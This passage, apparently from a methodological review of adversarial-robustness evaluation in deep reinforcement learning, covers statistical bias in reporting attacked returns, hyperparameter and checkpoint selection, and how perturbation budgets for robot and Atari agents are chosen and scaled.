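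Suppose 432 attackers are equally strong, each plays 50 episodes, and the standard deviation of the episode returns is 600. Each attacker's average return then has a standard error of 600/√50, or about 85. The lowest of 432 independent, normally distributed errors averages 3.0 standard errors below zero, so the reported minimum will be about 250 points too low. The table gives the bias for other search sizes.

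| Equally strong attackers | Bias with 50 episodes each | Bias with 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 173 | 39 |
| 200 | 233 | 52 |
| 432 | 254 | 57 |
| 2,328 | 295 | 66 |

With 50 episodes per attacker, increasing the number of attackers from 30 to 2,328 adds only about 120 points to the bias. Running more episodes reduces the bias much more than testing fewer attackers does, and the 1,000 episodes that Andam and colleagues ran for each attacker would keep it below 70 points in this example. Testing every attacker from the same starting positions can also reduce the bias, because all the attackers then share some of the luck, and that part doesn't affect which one scores lowest.

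The bias from taking the minimum score can differ greatly between two agents in the same table. In the 2021 Hopper results, the standard deviation among episodes under the strongest attacker was 9 for the undefended PPO agent and 791 for the defended SA-PPO agent. If those standard deviations applied to about 150 equally strong attackers, the bias would be 3 points for PPO and about 300 for SA-PPO. Taking the minimum could therefore have hidden part of SA-PPO's advantage.

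Choosing the attacker on one set of episodes and scoring it on another removes the selection bias, because the luck that made the attacker look strongest doesn't carry over to fresh episodes. In the example with 432 attackers, the search takes 21,600 episodes. Running the chosen attacker for another 1,000 would add less than 5% to that total and give a standard error of 19. The attacker doesn't need to be trained again, because the claim is only that an attacker this damaging exists.

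Re-scoring the selected attacker doesn't make up for a weak search. If a stronger attacker exists outside the list, the fresh average will be accurate for the selected attacker but will overstate the agent's robustness to the stronger one.

### Choosing a defence by its reported score

Keeping only the strongest attacker is legitimate, but a claim about a defence is about agents that others will train, so reporting only the best of many training runs makes the defence look better than it is.

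To select each method's settings, Andam and colleagues first discarded agents with poor natural returns. They tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen learned attackers and eliminated the agents that weren't robust. They then ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and chose the settings with the best robust performance. They don't report new training runs for the chosen settings, so the scores in their main table are probably the same ones they used to make the selection.

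Picking the finalist with the best score inflates that score by an amount that depends on the number of finalists, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose ten equally good settings reach the last stage, and each is scored by its average over three agents. With a between-run standard deviation of 800, each average has a standard error of 462. The highest of the ten averages will then be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 710 points.

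All six methods went through the same stages, so part of the bias cancels in a comparison, but not all of it if some methods have more settings to choose from. Judging by the listed values, SA-Reg and RADIAL had at most 72 combinations each, while Advis had at least 135, not counting the choice among three estimators and three versions of its loss. In a simple search over equally good settings, the best of 135 three-run averages would exceed the best of 72 by about 100 points. Advis leads RADIAL by 83 on HalfCheetah. Advis, the new method, was not the only one with this advantage, as WocaR may have had up to 324 combinations.

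Selection can also favour a baseline. It probably did in 2021, when Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that produced the best median agent for their SA-PPO baseline. They also plotted SA-PPO's score on Hopper at a range of strengths. SA-PPO didn't match the best ATLA agents at any of them, and its natural return fell to 1,436 at the highest strength. Such a plot is good evidence that a baseline didn't lose merely because of a badly chosen setting.

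The training budgets in that comparison were less even. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the PPO agents trained for 2 million steps and the ATLA agents for 5 million. Zhang and colleagues state that longer training doesn't help PPO under strong attacks. This answers the objection about unequal training for undefended agents, but not necessarily for SA-PPO.

A baseline's code can matter as much as its settings. Andam and colleagues rewrote the earlier defences and found several differences between papers and programs:

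- The original SA-PPO code added too little noise when searching for the perturbation that changes the action most. The search starts at a point where the gradient is zero, so without enough noise it barely moves early in training. Later projects built on this code and inherited the error.
- RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper.
- WocaR's code left out the weights that were supposed to give priority to critical states.

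The 2026 versions also omit the smoothness penalty that earlier papers added to some methods. This makes each method's contribution clearer, but a method's scores can no longer be compared with those reported under the same name in earlier papers. WocaR's lowest score on Walker2d was 3,791 in the 2025 paper by Nakanishi and colleagues but 185 in the 2026 paper. The larger attack search may explain some of the difference, but the training code and simulator version also changed.

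### Choosing when to stop training

The experimenter has to decide which agent from a training run to keep. Besides the Hopper agent described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA agents of the same kind on three other tasks at five points during training. The table gives the average returns under the Robust Sarsa attack.

| Task | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
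| Walker2d | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 216 | 1,903 | 3,040 | 3,040 | 4,136 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,986 | 3,986 | 4,911 | 4,571 | 4,806 |

(The repeated scores on Ant and HalfCheetah also have identical standard deviations, so they may be copying errors.)

The Hopper agent scores 937 points higher at 80% of training than at the end. With 50 episodes per checkpoint, the gap is about 7.5 standard errors, so the two checkpoints almost certainly perform differently under this attack. Reporting the best of the five checkpoints instead of the last would raise the score by 937 points on Hopper, 105 on HalfCheetah and 0 on the other two tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the final agents in their main table, which avoids this inflation.

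Keeping an earlier checkpoint may be a real improvement if training sometimes makes an agent less robust. The stopping rule is then part of the method, so researchers have to fix it in advance and apply it to every run, including those of the baselines. They also need to attack the chosen checkpoint again with newly trained attackers. The Robust Sarsa score of 3,181 is the reason for choosing that checkpoint, so it can't also be an unbiased test of it. SA-RL lowered the final agent's score further and might do the same to the earlier version.

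### Separate seeds for tuning and reporting

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 guide by Andrew Patterson and colleagues, recommends splitting experiments into two stages. Researchers first try many settings with a few seeds each and choose the best one. They then train new agents at that setting with seeds they haven't used, and report only the new results, because including the first-stage scores in the final average would bring back the selection bias.

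In the example with ten finalists, the first stage takes 30 training runs and overstates the winner's score by about 710 points. Training ten new agents at the chosen setting removes that bias and gives a standard error of 253 points. The same ten runs can also give a confidence interval and an estimate of the spread between agents, which the winner's three first-stage runs can't do well.

New seeds don't guarantee that the chosen setting is the best one. Suppose one setting is on average 400 points better than another, and the between-run standard deviation is 800. A comparison with three runs of each will pick the worse setting about 27% of the time. The second stage then gives an unbiased score for an inferior version of the method. This can make a baseline look weak even when it was treated fairly, so it makes sense to run more seeds for the few settings close to the top.

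Robustness experiments should also use separate attackers for tuning and final testing. Tuning a defence against one set of attackers favours settings that happen to resist those attackers, and these settings may work only because of weaknesses in how the attackers were trained. For the final test, researchers should train new attackers against the new agents and include at least one kind of attack not used in tuning. For example, an agent chosen for its resistance to PPO-trained attackers should also be tested against SAC-trained ones.

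## What does a perturbation budget stand for, and how are budgets set?

Experiments on Hopper usually set the perturbation budget at ε = 0.075, which limits how far an attacker may move each normalised reading. The equivalent limit in radians or metres per second depends on how the experimenter normalised the readings, so two experiments with the same ε can allow different amounts of physical error.

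### What a budget has to specify

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues defined the attacker's limit as a set $B(s)$, which contains every false observation the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. The set can have any shape, so it could contain only the readings that a particular faulty sensor might produce. In their experiments they used a simpler limit, under which the attacker can change each reading by at most ε. Repeating such an experiment requires several details besides the value of ε.

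What aakes budget allows depends partly on the norm, the way of measuring a perturbation's size. If all 11 of Hopper's readings move by 0.075, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.075 × √11, or about 0.25. A Euclidean budget of 0.25 permits that perturbation, but it also lets the attacker move a single reading by 0.25 and leave the others alone. For Ant, which has 111 readings, moving every reading by 0.15 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.58.

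Clipping can also change what an attack does. The PPO agents in the 2020 paper clip each normalised reading to the range from −10 to 10. If a reading is 12, an attack applied after clipping can lower the value from 10 to 9.925. An attack applied before clipping lowers the reading to 11.925, which the agent still clips to 10, so the attack has no effect. Such extreme readings are rare in robot tasks, but image pixels are often at their limits, where they can change in only one direction. A black pixel, for example, can only become brighter.

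The effect of a budget also depends on which readings the attacker may alter. In Ant, 84 of the 111 observed numbers describe contact forces, and in some versions of the simulator they are always zero. Ordinary training never adjusts the network's weights for an input that is always zero, so those weights keep their random starting values. An attacker who sets these inputs to 0.15 can therefore change the agent's action through readings that carry no information, which the agent could have ignored without performing worse. A defence might look good on Ant partly because it suppresses these inputs.

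A perturbation budget usually limits each step separately. A limit on the total over an episode would let an attacker use larger perturbations on fewer steps. Over 1,000 steps, a total of 75 would allow a perturbation of 0.075 at every step, or 0.75 at 100 steps. The second attack could easily be worse for a hopping robot, because a single fall is enough to make it fail.

The attacker may also switch from +ε to −ε from one step to the next. Suppose a joint angle in Hopper has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, so that ε = 0.075 allows an error of 0.015 radians. The reported angle can then jump by 0.03 radians in 0.008 seconds, the time between two steps. That corresponds to a joint speed of 3.75 radians per second, although the velocity reading may hardly have changed. A slightly miscalibrated sensor would have nearly the same error at every step. The standard budget allows that error but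 also many that no ordinary fault would cause.

The budget ε is often set for training as well as testing. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO with a penalty for perturbations up to a limit that rose from zero to the test budget over the first three quarters of training, then stayed there. The defended agent was therefore trained for the same budget it was tested on. A paper needs to state both values, even when they are equal.

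### Where the usual values came from

The table lists the budgets for simulated robots in the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues. It gives the source of each value, citing the 2020 paper when a value appears in both.

| Task | Readings | ε | Training algorithm | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | PPO and DDPG | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | PPO and DDPG | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
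| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | PPO | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | DDPG | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | PPO | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | PPO | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | DDPG | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | DDPG | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |

Later papers mostly use four of these values: 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. There is little stated justification for these values. The 2020 paper's experimental section and descriptions of the training settings don't explain why it uses 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues wrote only that they set ε similarly to the 2020 paper, which had no value for HalfCheetah and a different one for Ant. In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues adopted the four values because earlier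 studies commonly used them. Papers from 2026 still use them so that readers can compare scores.

The original budget for Hopper is 0.075, although the appendix table in the 2020 paper gives 0.05. That table's caption says its Robust Sarsa scores are the same as those in the main table, and the DDPG results for Hopper are also listed with a budget of 0.075.

For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of a pixel's range. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so this budget allows a change of one level, the smallest it can store. Their table compares their results with those from a 2019 paper by Marc Fischer and colleagues under the same budget, so they may have taken this value from earlier work too.

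One defended agent kept its perfect score on Pong at a budget of 1/255, so a better defence could not show an improvement there. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik proposed training agents against progressively larger perturbations, starting each stage from the best agents of the previous one. They reported robustness on Pong at up to 25/255, compared with 5/255 for the best earlier method. A change of 25/255 is about a tenth of the full brightness range, which a person could see.

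### Whose standard deviation?

Normalising a reading means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation σ. If the normalised reading may move by ε, the physical reading $x$ may move by

$$|\hat{x} - x| \le \varepsilon\sigma$$

The average cancels out but σ remains, and σ depends on how the agent moves. Suppose agents A and B control the same robot, and B moves its joints faster. The standard deviation of a joint's velocity is 1.0 radians per second for A and 2.0 for B, while that of the joint's angle is 0.2 radians for both.

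| Largest permitted error | Agent A, ε = 0.075 | Agent B, ε = 0.075 | Agent B, ε = 0.0375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity (radians per second) | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Joint angle (radians) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0075 |

If ε is scaled by each agent's own standard deviations, the same ε allows twice as large a velocity error for B as for A. Halving ε for B would equalise the velocity errors but make the angle errors unequal. In general, no single ε for B can match A's physical budget on every reading, so the experimenter has to set a limit for each reading.

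For their DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the standard deviations once, from an undefended agent's data, and using them for every agent on the task, so that all agents face the same physical perturbation. But a team that repeats the experiment with its own undefended agent will get different standard deviations. On Walker2d, the undefended DDPG agent's return averaged 1,870, with a standard deviation of 1,418 between episodes. Its data probably mixed long walks with early falls, and the mix might differ in another run. Publishing the original values used for scaling would remove this source of variation.

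PPO programs usually keep a running average and standard deviation of the observations each agent receives during training. If the experiments used these to set the attack's scale, defended and undefended agents faced different physical budgets. The difference could be large on HalfCheetah, where Zhang and colleagues reported natural returns of 7,117 for the PPO agent and 3,632 for the SA-PPO agent. The reward at each of the 1,000 steps is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions, so the PPO agent ran about twice as fast. If its velocity readings also varied twice as much, the attacker could add errors twice as large to them. Under the strongest attack, the PPO agent's return fell to −660, while the SA-PPO agent's fell only to 3,028. Unequal perturbations might explain some of this gap.

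Comparisons between training algorithms also depend on how ε is scaled. Nakanishi and colleagues tested PPO and SAC agents at the same ε on each task. On HalfCheetah, the undefended SAC agent had a natural return of 10,985, compared with 5,917 for the PPO agent. If each agent had its own normaliser, the same ε would probably correspond to larger physical errors for the faster SAC agent. SAC implementations often use raw observations, in which case the experimenter has to choose a scale for ε before the comparison is meaningful.

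A larger ε can allow a smaller physical perturbation. In Ant, the budget is 0.2 for DDPG and 0.15 for PPO, but the undefended DDPG agent had a return of only 1,487, against 5,687 for the PPO agent. If a reading's standard deviation is more than a third larger for the PPO agent, its budget of 0.15 allows a larger physical error than the DDPG agent's 0.2.

Scaling the budget to each agent is reasonable when studying how smoothly networks respond, because the networks receive normalised inputs and an equal ε disturbs those inputs equally. But to decide which defence to install on a given robot, experimenters should use the same physical limits for every agent, since the robot's sensors don't become half as accurate when a new policy makes it run twice as fast. Experimenters who have already used separate scales can repeat the final attacks with a shared one and see whether the ranking changes.

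### Grounds for choosing a budget

The main reason to use a conventional budget is to compare new scores with earlier ones, which also requires the same normalisation, clipping and simulator. A convention can also stop being useful when the training algorithm changes. On Hopper at ε = 0.075, the strongest attack that Nakanishi and colleagues found cut an undefended PPO agent's return from 3,018 to 871, but an undefended SAC agent's only from 3,199 to 2,979. All five SAC agents, defended or not, scored between 2,947 and 3,212 under their strongest attacks, so Hopper at that budget is a poor test of whether a defence for SAC works.

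The 2020 budgets look as if they were chosen to make undefended agents fail. Excluding Reacher, where returns are negative, the undefended agents kept 9% to 42% of their natural returns under the strongest attack, while the better SA-trained agent in each comparison kept 40% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't describe choosing the budgets this way, and the pattern doesn't prove that they did, because a budget at which every agent survives or every agent fails would make the comparison uninformative.

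Setting the budget at the point where the undefended agent fails lets the experiment separate good defences from bad ones, but that point depends on the attack. On Walker2d at ε = 0.05, the undefended PPO agent scored 4,589 under the critic attack, almost the same as its natural return of 4,620, but 914 under Robust Sarsa. A researcher with only the critic attack would have called this budget harmless and chosen a larger one. The failure point also does not show whether errors of that size occur in practice, and a budget chosen to make the baseline look bad will exaggerate the benefit of any defence that works at all.

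Sensor specifications can tie the budget to the errors of real sensors. If a sensor's error in reading $i$ is at most $d_i$, and the readings have standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the normalised limit is $d_i/\sigma_i$. For example, an angle sensor accurate to 0.002 radians, whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, has a limit of 0.01. A velocity estimate accurate to 0.1 radians per second, with a standard deviation of 2, has a limit of 0.05. Using 0.05 for both would overstate the angle sensor's error fivefold. Separate limits are easy to implement, since the attack program only has to clip each reading to its own range.

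Manufacturers often give a typical error instead of a maximum, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off. If errors are normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of readings. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 11 readings each, about 30 of the 11,000 readings would fall outside that limit. To cover every reading in an episode with 95% probability, the limit has to be about 4.6 standard deviations. An attacker who can use that full limit at every step is far more harmful than the sensor, whose errors are mostly much smaller and aren't chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses. Surviving such an attack would therefore be strong evidence that the agent can handle the sensor, but failing would be only weak evidence that it can't.

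For images, researchers often justify a small budget by saying that a person would not notice the change. This argument makes sense if someone watches the same images as the agent and could step in, but it doesn't apply to a list of joint angles that nobody looks at. A closer equivalent for robots would be a program that checks whether the readings agree with each other, for instance whether a joint's reported positions match its reported velocity. The budget would then be the set of perturbations that the program does not flag.

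There is also an upper limit to what any defence can achieve. The attacker can make two states $s$ and $s'$ look identical if some false observation lies within ε of both. With a separate limit on each reading, this is possible exactly when

$$\|s - s'\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon$$

because the attacker can then report the midpoint. A policy that sees only the current observation will act in the same way in both states, even if one calls for a left turn and the other for a right turn. If a reading is normally distributed, the attacker can give two randomly chosen values the same appearance in 8% of cases at ε = 0.075, in 17% at 0.15 and in 97% at 1.5. (Hiding the difference between two states requires doing this for all their readings at once.)

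The budget of 1.5 for Reacher may be close to this limit. Reacher's agent moves a simulated two-jointed arm to touch a target with its fingertip. In the standard version, the simulator places the target at random in a disc of radius 0.2 metres, so each of the target's coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. At ε = 1.5, the attacker can therefore shift each reported coordinate by up to 0.15 metres, which is enough to make 71% of targets appear to be at the centre of the disc. To hide the target's true position, it would also have to alter the reported gap between fingertip and target, which gives much of the same information.

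Without an attack, the SA-DDPG agents on Reacher had returns of −5.4 and −5.2, and the strongest attacks lowered these to −12.1 and −12.4. That is no better than an arm that never moved, which would score about −11.7. Its fingertip starts about 0.21 metres from the centre of the disc and would be 0.235 metres from the target on average, and the agent loses that distance in reward at each of 50 steps. The defence still prevented a lot of harm, since the undefended agent scored −27.9 under attack. These scores don't rule out that another policy could do better at this budget.

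On images, the limit depends on contrast. If a ball is 100 brightness levels lighter than its background, the attacker needs a budget of at least 50/255 to hide it, darkening the ball by 50 levels and lightening the background by 50. At 25/255, the ball would still stand out, so a failure would be due to the policy.

An agent with a memory can sometimes do better than the formula suggests, because two states that look alike now may have different histories. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the attacker can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. Without an attacker, the best policy reaches the goal easily, but the worst attacker makes it hit a trap repeatedly. They used a planning program to compute a policy with eight internal memory states, and it earned close to the full reward against the same attacker. However, they computed this policy using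 the attacker's known behaviour, so a new attacker might defeat it.

An experiment can use more than one of these grounds, since they suit different questions. A team planning to put an agent on a real robot should first base the budget on the robot's sensors, in physical units, and check that it leaves the important states distinguishable. The team can also test at the conventional value to compare its results with earlier work. A conventional budget is a fair choice for comparing algorithms in simulation if some undefended agent fails at it and no defended agent gets a perfect score.

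### Budgets for dynamics and actions

When the perturbation changes the robot or its surroundings, the budget is usually a range for each physical parameter, such as the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor. In the approach Nakanishi and colleagues describe in their review of related work, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a set of parameters ω, which typically stay fixed during an episode. The experimenter or attacker chooses ω once and the agent has the rest of the episode to cope with it, whereas an attacker who alters observations makes a new choice at every step.

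The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which Adil Zouitine and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides standard ranges of this kind for six simulated robot tasks. The ranges have physical units and don't depend on the agent, which avoids the normalisation problem. Choosing a range still requires judgement. A parameter's usual value may not lie in the middle of its range. If friction can fall to half its usual value or rise to double, for example, the range extends further above the usual value than below it in absolute terms. A range of 50% either way could also be harmless for one parameter but make the task physically impossible for another.

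Searching such a budget is often easier than searching for perturbed observations. Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, and the experimenter can test them all without training an attacker. At 50 episodes per combination, this takes 50,000 episodes for each agent. The worst combination could still lie between the grid points. Each extra parameter also multiplies the work by ten, so the experimenter needs a learned attacker or another search method when many parameters vary.

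Some attackers instead push the robot with an external force at every step. Their budget is the largest permitted force, and the experimenter also has to state where on the body it acts. Nakanishi and colleagues note that agents that withstand such pushes often cope better with changes in mass or friction too. However, a force limit in newtons doesn't convert into a range of masses.

*Robust Gymnasium: A Unified Modular Benchmark for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Shangding Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment. Users can choose the kind and strength of disturbance, so naming only the benchmark doesn't specify a paper's perturbation budget. Disturbed rewards matter only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses rewards to choose its actions.

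For perturbed actions, the budget can be a limit on the change to each motor command, or the attacker's share of control. Chen Tessler and colleagues studied two ways of sharing control in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). In one, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the robot carries out a weighted average of the two actions, with weight α on the attacker's. With α = 0.1 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the first attacker has full control for about 100 steps, while the second has a 10% weight in every command. A robot that can absorb a small constant disturbance may still fall over when an attacker takes full control for a few steps.

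## How does the choice of budget change the conclusion?

On Hopper, Advis had the lowest natural return of the six methods that Andam and colleagues compared, but the highest return under attack at ε = 0.075. The ranking must change somewhere between budgets of 0 and 0.075, but a table with a single budget can't show where.

A robustness curve plots an agent's attacked return against the perturbation budget. The ideal curve for a fixed policy π is

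$$J^*(\varepsilon) = \min_{\nu \in N_\varepsilon} J(\pi, \nu)$$

where $N_\varepsilon$ contains every attack rule that stays within ε. At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, so the curve starts at the agent's natural return. For the rest of the curve, best-attack scores give only upper bounds.

The Advis paper gives enough numbers to show one case where two methods swap rank as the budget changes. The table compares Advis with SA-Reg, the smoothness penalty from SA-PPO, on Hopper. All the attacked returns are under the Robust Sarsa attack.

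| ε | SA-Reg | Advis | Advis minus SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,555 | 2,600 | −955 |
| 0.05 | 1,366 | 2,006 | 640 |
| 0.075 | 1,363 | 1,613 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,079 | 1,116 | 37 |

If the gap changes linearly between the first two budgets, it crosses zero at 0.05 × 955/(955 + 640), or about 0.03. If the trend from 0.075 to 0.1 continues, the gap returns to zero at about 0.104. Advis would then lead only between about 0.03 and 0.104, and the conventional budget of 0.075 is well inside that range.

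Both crossing points are rough estimates. An agent may keep its full return up to some budget and then collapse, so the first crossing could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.05. The curves may already have met at 0.1, where the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors even if we treat the 1,000 test episodes as the sample. Another attack could move both points. At 0.075, SA-RL did more damage to both methods than Robust Sarsa, and the gap between the two methods' best-attack scores was 441 instead of 250.

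### Floors, ceilings and crossings

When the budget is too small, every method keeps its natural return, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The threshold depends on the attack. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), who developed PROTECTED, tested four defences on Hopper at ε = 0.075.

| Defence | No attack | Random noise | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 1,232 |
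| PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,325 | 2,521 |
| WocaR | 3,616 | 3,633 | 2,579 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 | 3,653 | 2,896 |

Random noise lowered each defence's return by at most 4% from its natural return, and the four defences ranked in the same order as they did without an attack. The noise test therefore gave almost no information beyond the natural returns. With the same budget, the PA-AD attack lowered the defences' returns by between 21% and 63%.

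When the budget is too large, every method fails. On Walker2d at ε = 0.1, the Robust Sarsa attack cut SA-Reg's return from 6,129 to 107 and RADIAL's from 3,114 to 476. The 369-point gap is many times its standard error if episodes are treated as the sample, but the robot didn't walk normally with either method. At such a budget, a clear statistical difference may have no practical value. Equal scores don't mean equal robustness either, because two methods that fail at very different budgets can have the same low return.

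Between these extremes, two methods' curves can cross. On Walker2d, SA-Reg was ahead of RADIAL at ε = 0.05, by 803 to 543, but behind at 0.075, by 410 to 542. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 0.067. It might be higher with plain means, because the interquartile mean drops the best quarter of episodes. SA-Reg's returns at 0.05 had a standard deviation of 1,691, so some episodes must have scored far above 803. With only three training runs per method, the order could also change if the experiment were repeated.

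### What happened when researchers varied ε

Three studies compared defences at several budgets.

| Study | Comparison | Attacks in the sweep | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA-PPO with undefended PPO | Several, including Robust Sarsa | SA-PPO ahead at every tested budget |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PROTECTED with PA-ATLA and WocaR | Random noise only | PROTECTED usually ahead, but level on Hopper at large ε |
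| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | Advis with SA-Reg and RADIAL | Robust Sarsa only | Advis first throughout; the other two swap on Walker2d |

The 2020 sweep is good evidence that SA-PPO's advantage over PPO didn't depend on one value of ε. But it predates the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks, and an undefended agent is a weak baseline. Even against this baseline, SA-PPO's advantage could disappear when there was no attack. On Walker2d, one of the two SA-PPO agents had a slightly lower natural return than the PPO agent, but more than twice its return under the strongest attack.

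Sun and colleagues also varied ε in their 2021 paper on PA-AD, but to compare attacks on given agents. PA-AD generally did the most damage. Such a sweep helps in choosing an attack but doesn't rank defences.

In the 2026 sweep, Advis came first at all three budgets on all three tasks. Its lead over the runner-up nevertheless shrank with every increase in ε:

| Task | Smallest tested ε | Middle ε | Largest tested ε |
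|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.05, 0.075, 0.15) | 609 | 539 | 91 |
| Hopper (0.05, 0.075, 0.1) | 640 | 250 | 37 |
| Walker2d (0.05, 0.075, 0.1) | 2,387 | 1,394 | 434 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, part of the shrinkage may come from all the methods approaching failure. That can't explain the shrinkage on HalfCheetah, where RADIAL's return hardly changed as ε grew while Advis's kept falling. If both trends continued, RADIAL would overtake Advis at about ε = 0.165, 10% above the conventional budget. The conclusion that Advis is more robust than RADIAL on HalfCheetah therefore applies to a range of budgets, which may end just above the largest one tested.

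Unlike the other defences, PROTECTED deploys a set of policies, five in the main experiments. After each episode it uses the return to update the probability of choosing each policy, and it can take up to about 800 episodes to settle on the best one. As the noise grew, its return fell more slowly than PA-ATLA's and WocaR's on most tasks. On Hopper, all three methods had nearly identical returns at large ε, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that PROTECTED gives up little worst-case robustness.

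That inference is weak because random noise is not a worst-case attack at any budget, and the three methods would also score the same if none of them could still hop. The PA-AD results at 0.075 are better support, since PROTECTED scored 2,896 and WocaR 2,579.

Liu and colleagues also varied how often the attacker acted, which is another part of the budget. On Ant, they switched PA-AD on and off in cycles of different lengths, or at random, and PROTECTED kept a higher average return than the two other defences. This ranking was almost certain in advance. If an attacker is active in a share $q$ of episodes, a fixed policy's expected return is

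$$(1-q)\,J(0) + q\,J(\varepsilon)$$

where $J(0)$ is its natural return and $J(\varepsilon)$ its attacked return. This is a straight line in $q$, so two policies can change places only if one leads without an attack and the other leads under it. On Ant, PROTECTED led in both conditions.

On Hopper, Advis and SA-Reg do change places. With their natural returns and best-attack scores at ε = 0.075, the lines cross at $q$ = 955/1,396, or 68%. Someone who expects attacks in fewer than about two thirds of episodes should prefer SA-Reg, although it loses under attack. (The calculation treats interquartile means as ordinary means, so the figure is approximate.)

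### Scaling the perturbation to the state

A fixed budget can be too small in one state and too large in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly wrong observation on open ground, but the same error on the bridge makes crossing nearly impossible. If the agent has no other route, it learns nothing useful from training against that error, because no policy could succeed.

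Their solution limits the damage an attack may do instead of fixing its size. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving in state $s$ for action $a$ if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q^{\text{free}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right)$$

$Q^{\text{free}}$ is the best expected return after that action when nobody attacks. $Q^{\text{worst}}$ is the best expected return under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^{\xi}$ is the best expected return for a policy that has adapted to ξ. With α = 0 the attacker may do anything within the budget, and with α = 1 it is not allowed to lower the achievable return at all.

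Nobody can compute these optimal values for a large task, so the training program estimates them. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the agent and trains networks to predict that copy's return for each size of perturbation η. At each step:

1. An ordinary attack chooses the direction of the perturbation.
2. The program sets a minimum return, which lies a fraction α of the way from the return under constant full-strength attack to the return without one.
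3. It tries 40 sizes of perturbation and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the minimum.
4. It draws the actual size at random, with a 99% chance of staying below that limit.

Suppose the copy's predicted return is 100 without an attack and 20 under constant full-strength attack. With α = 0.6, the minimum predicted return is 68. On open ground, a full-strength perturbation now, followed by permitted ones, might leave a predicted return of 75, so the program allows it. On the bridge, the same perturbation might leave 30, so the program has to use a smaller one. Most perturbations are much smaller than the limit because their sizes are drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean is about 22% of the limit.

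The value of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Under ideal conditions, the agent should switch to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in natural return, or 1.5 times when α = 0.6. In a small grid world, an agent that planned against the full worst case avoided the path to the goal, while one that planned with α = 0.3 still reached the goal.

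In the main experiment, Schott and colleagues took a HalfCheetah agent trained with SAC for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million under attack. The attack takes one gradient step towards observations that lead to actions with a low estimated value. They compared three ways of setting the size of this step: a constant η, a random η drawn uniformly from a range, and the reward-preserving rule. They tested the agents at attack magnitudes from 0 to 0.2, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

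Agents trained at one constant magnitude were robust near that magnitude, but less so at much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained at random magnitudes were robust over a broader range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns than both groups, with and without attacks. In the appendix, however, specialised agents slightly outperformed the reward-preserving agent at some magnitudes under three kinds of attack, but did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

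The specialisation finding is plausible, but it comes from one task and three seeds. No attacker in the tests learned to plan ahead, and the agents faced the same kinds of attack in training and testing. The reward-preserving method's lead is less certain than the specialisation finding, because Schott and colleagues searched over three settings for their own method but only the range or size of η for the others.

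### Training budget and evaluation budget

If agents specialise in the budget they trained at, a test at a single budget favours whichever method was trained at that budget. The table gives an invented example in which both rows show the same algorithm.

| Training budget | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,300 | 1,900 |

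The first row leads by 500 when tested at a budget of 0.05, but the second leads by 1,300 at 0.15. If a paper labelled the rows as two different methods and tested at only one budget, readers would attribute the winner's lead to its algorithm, when it came entirely from the training budget.

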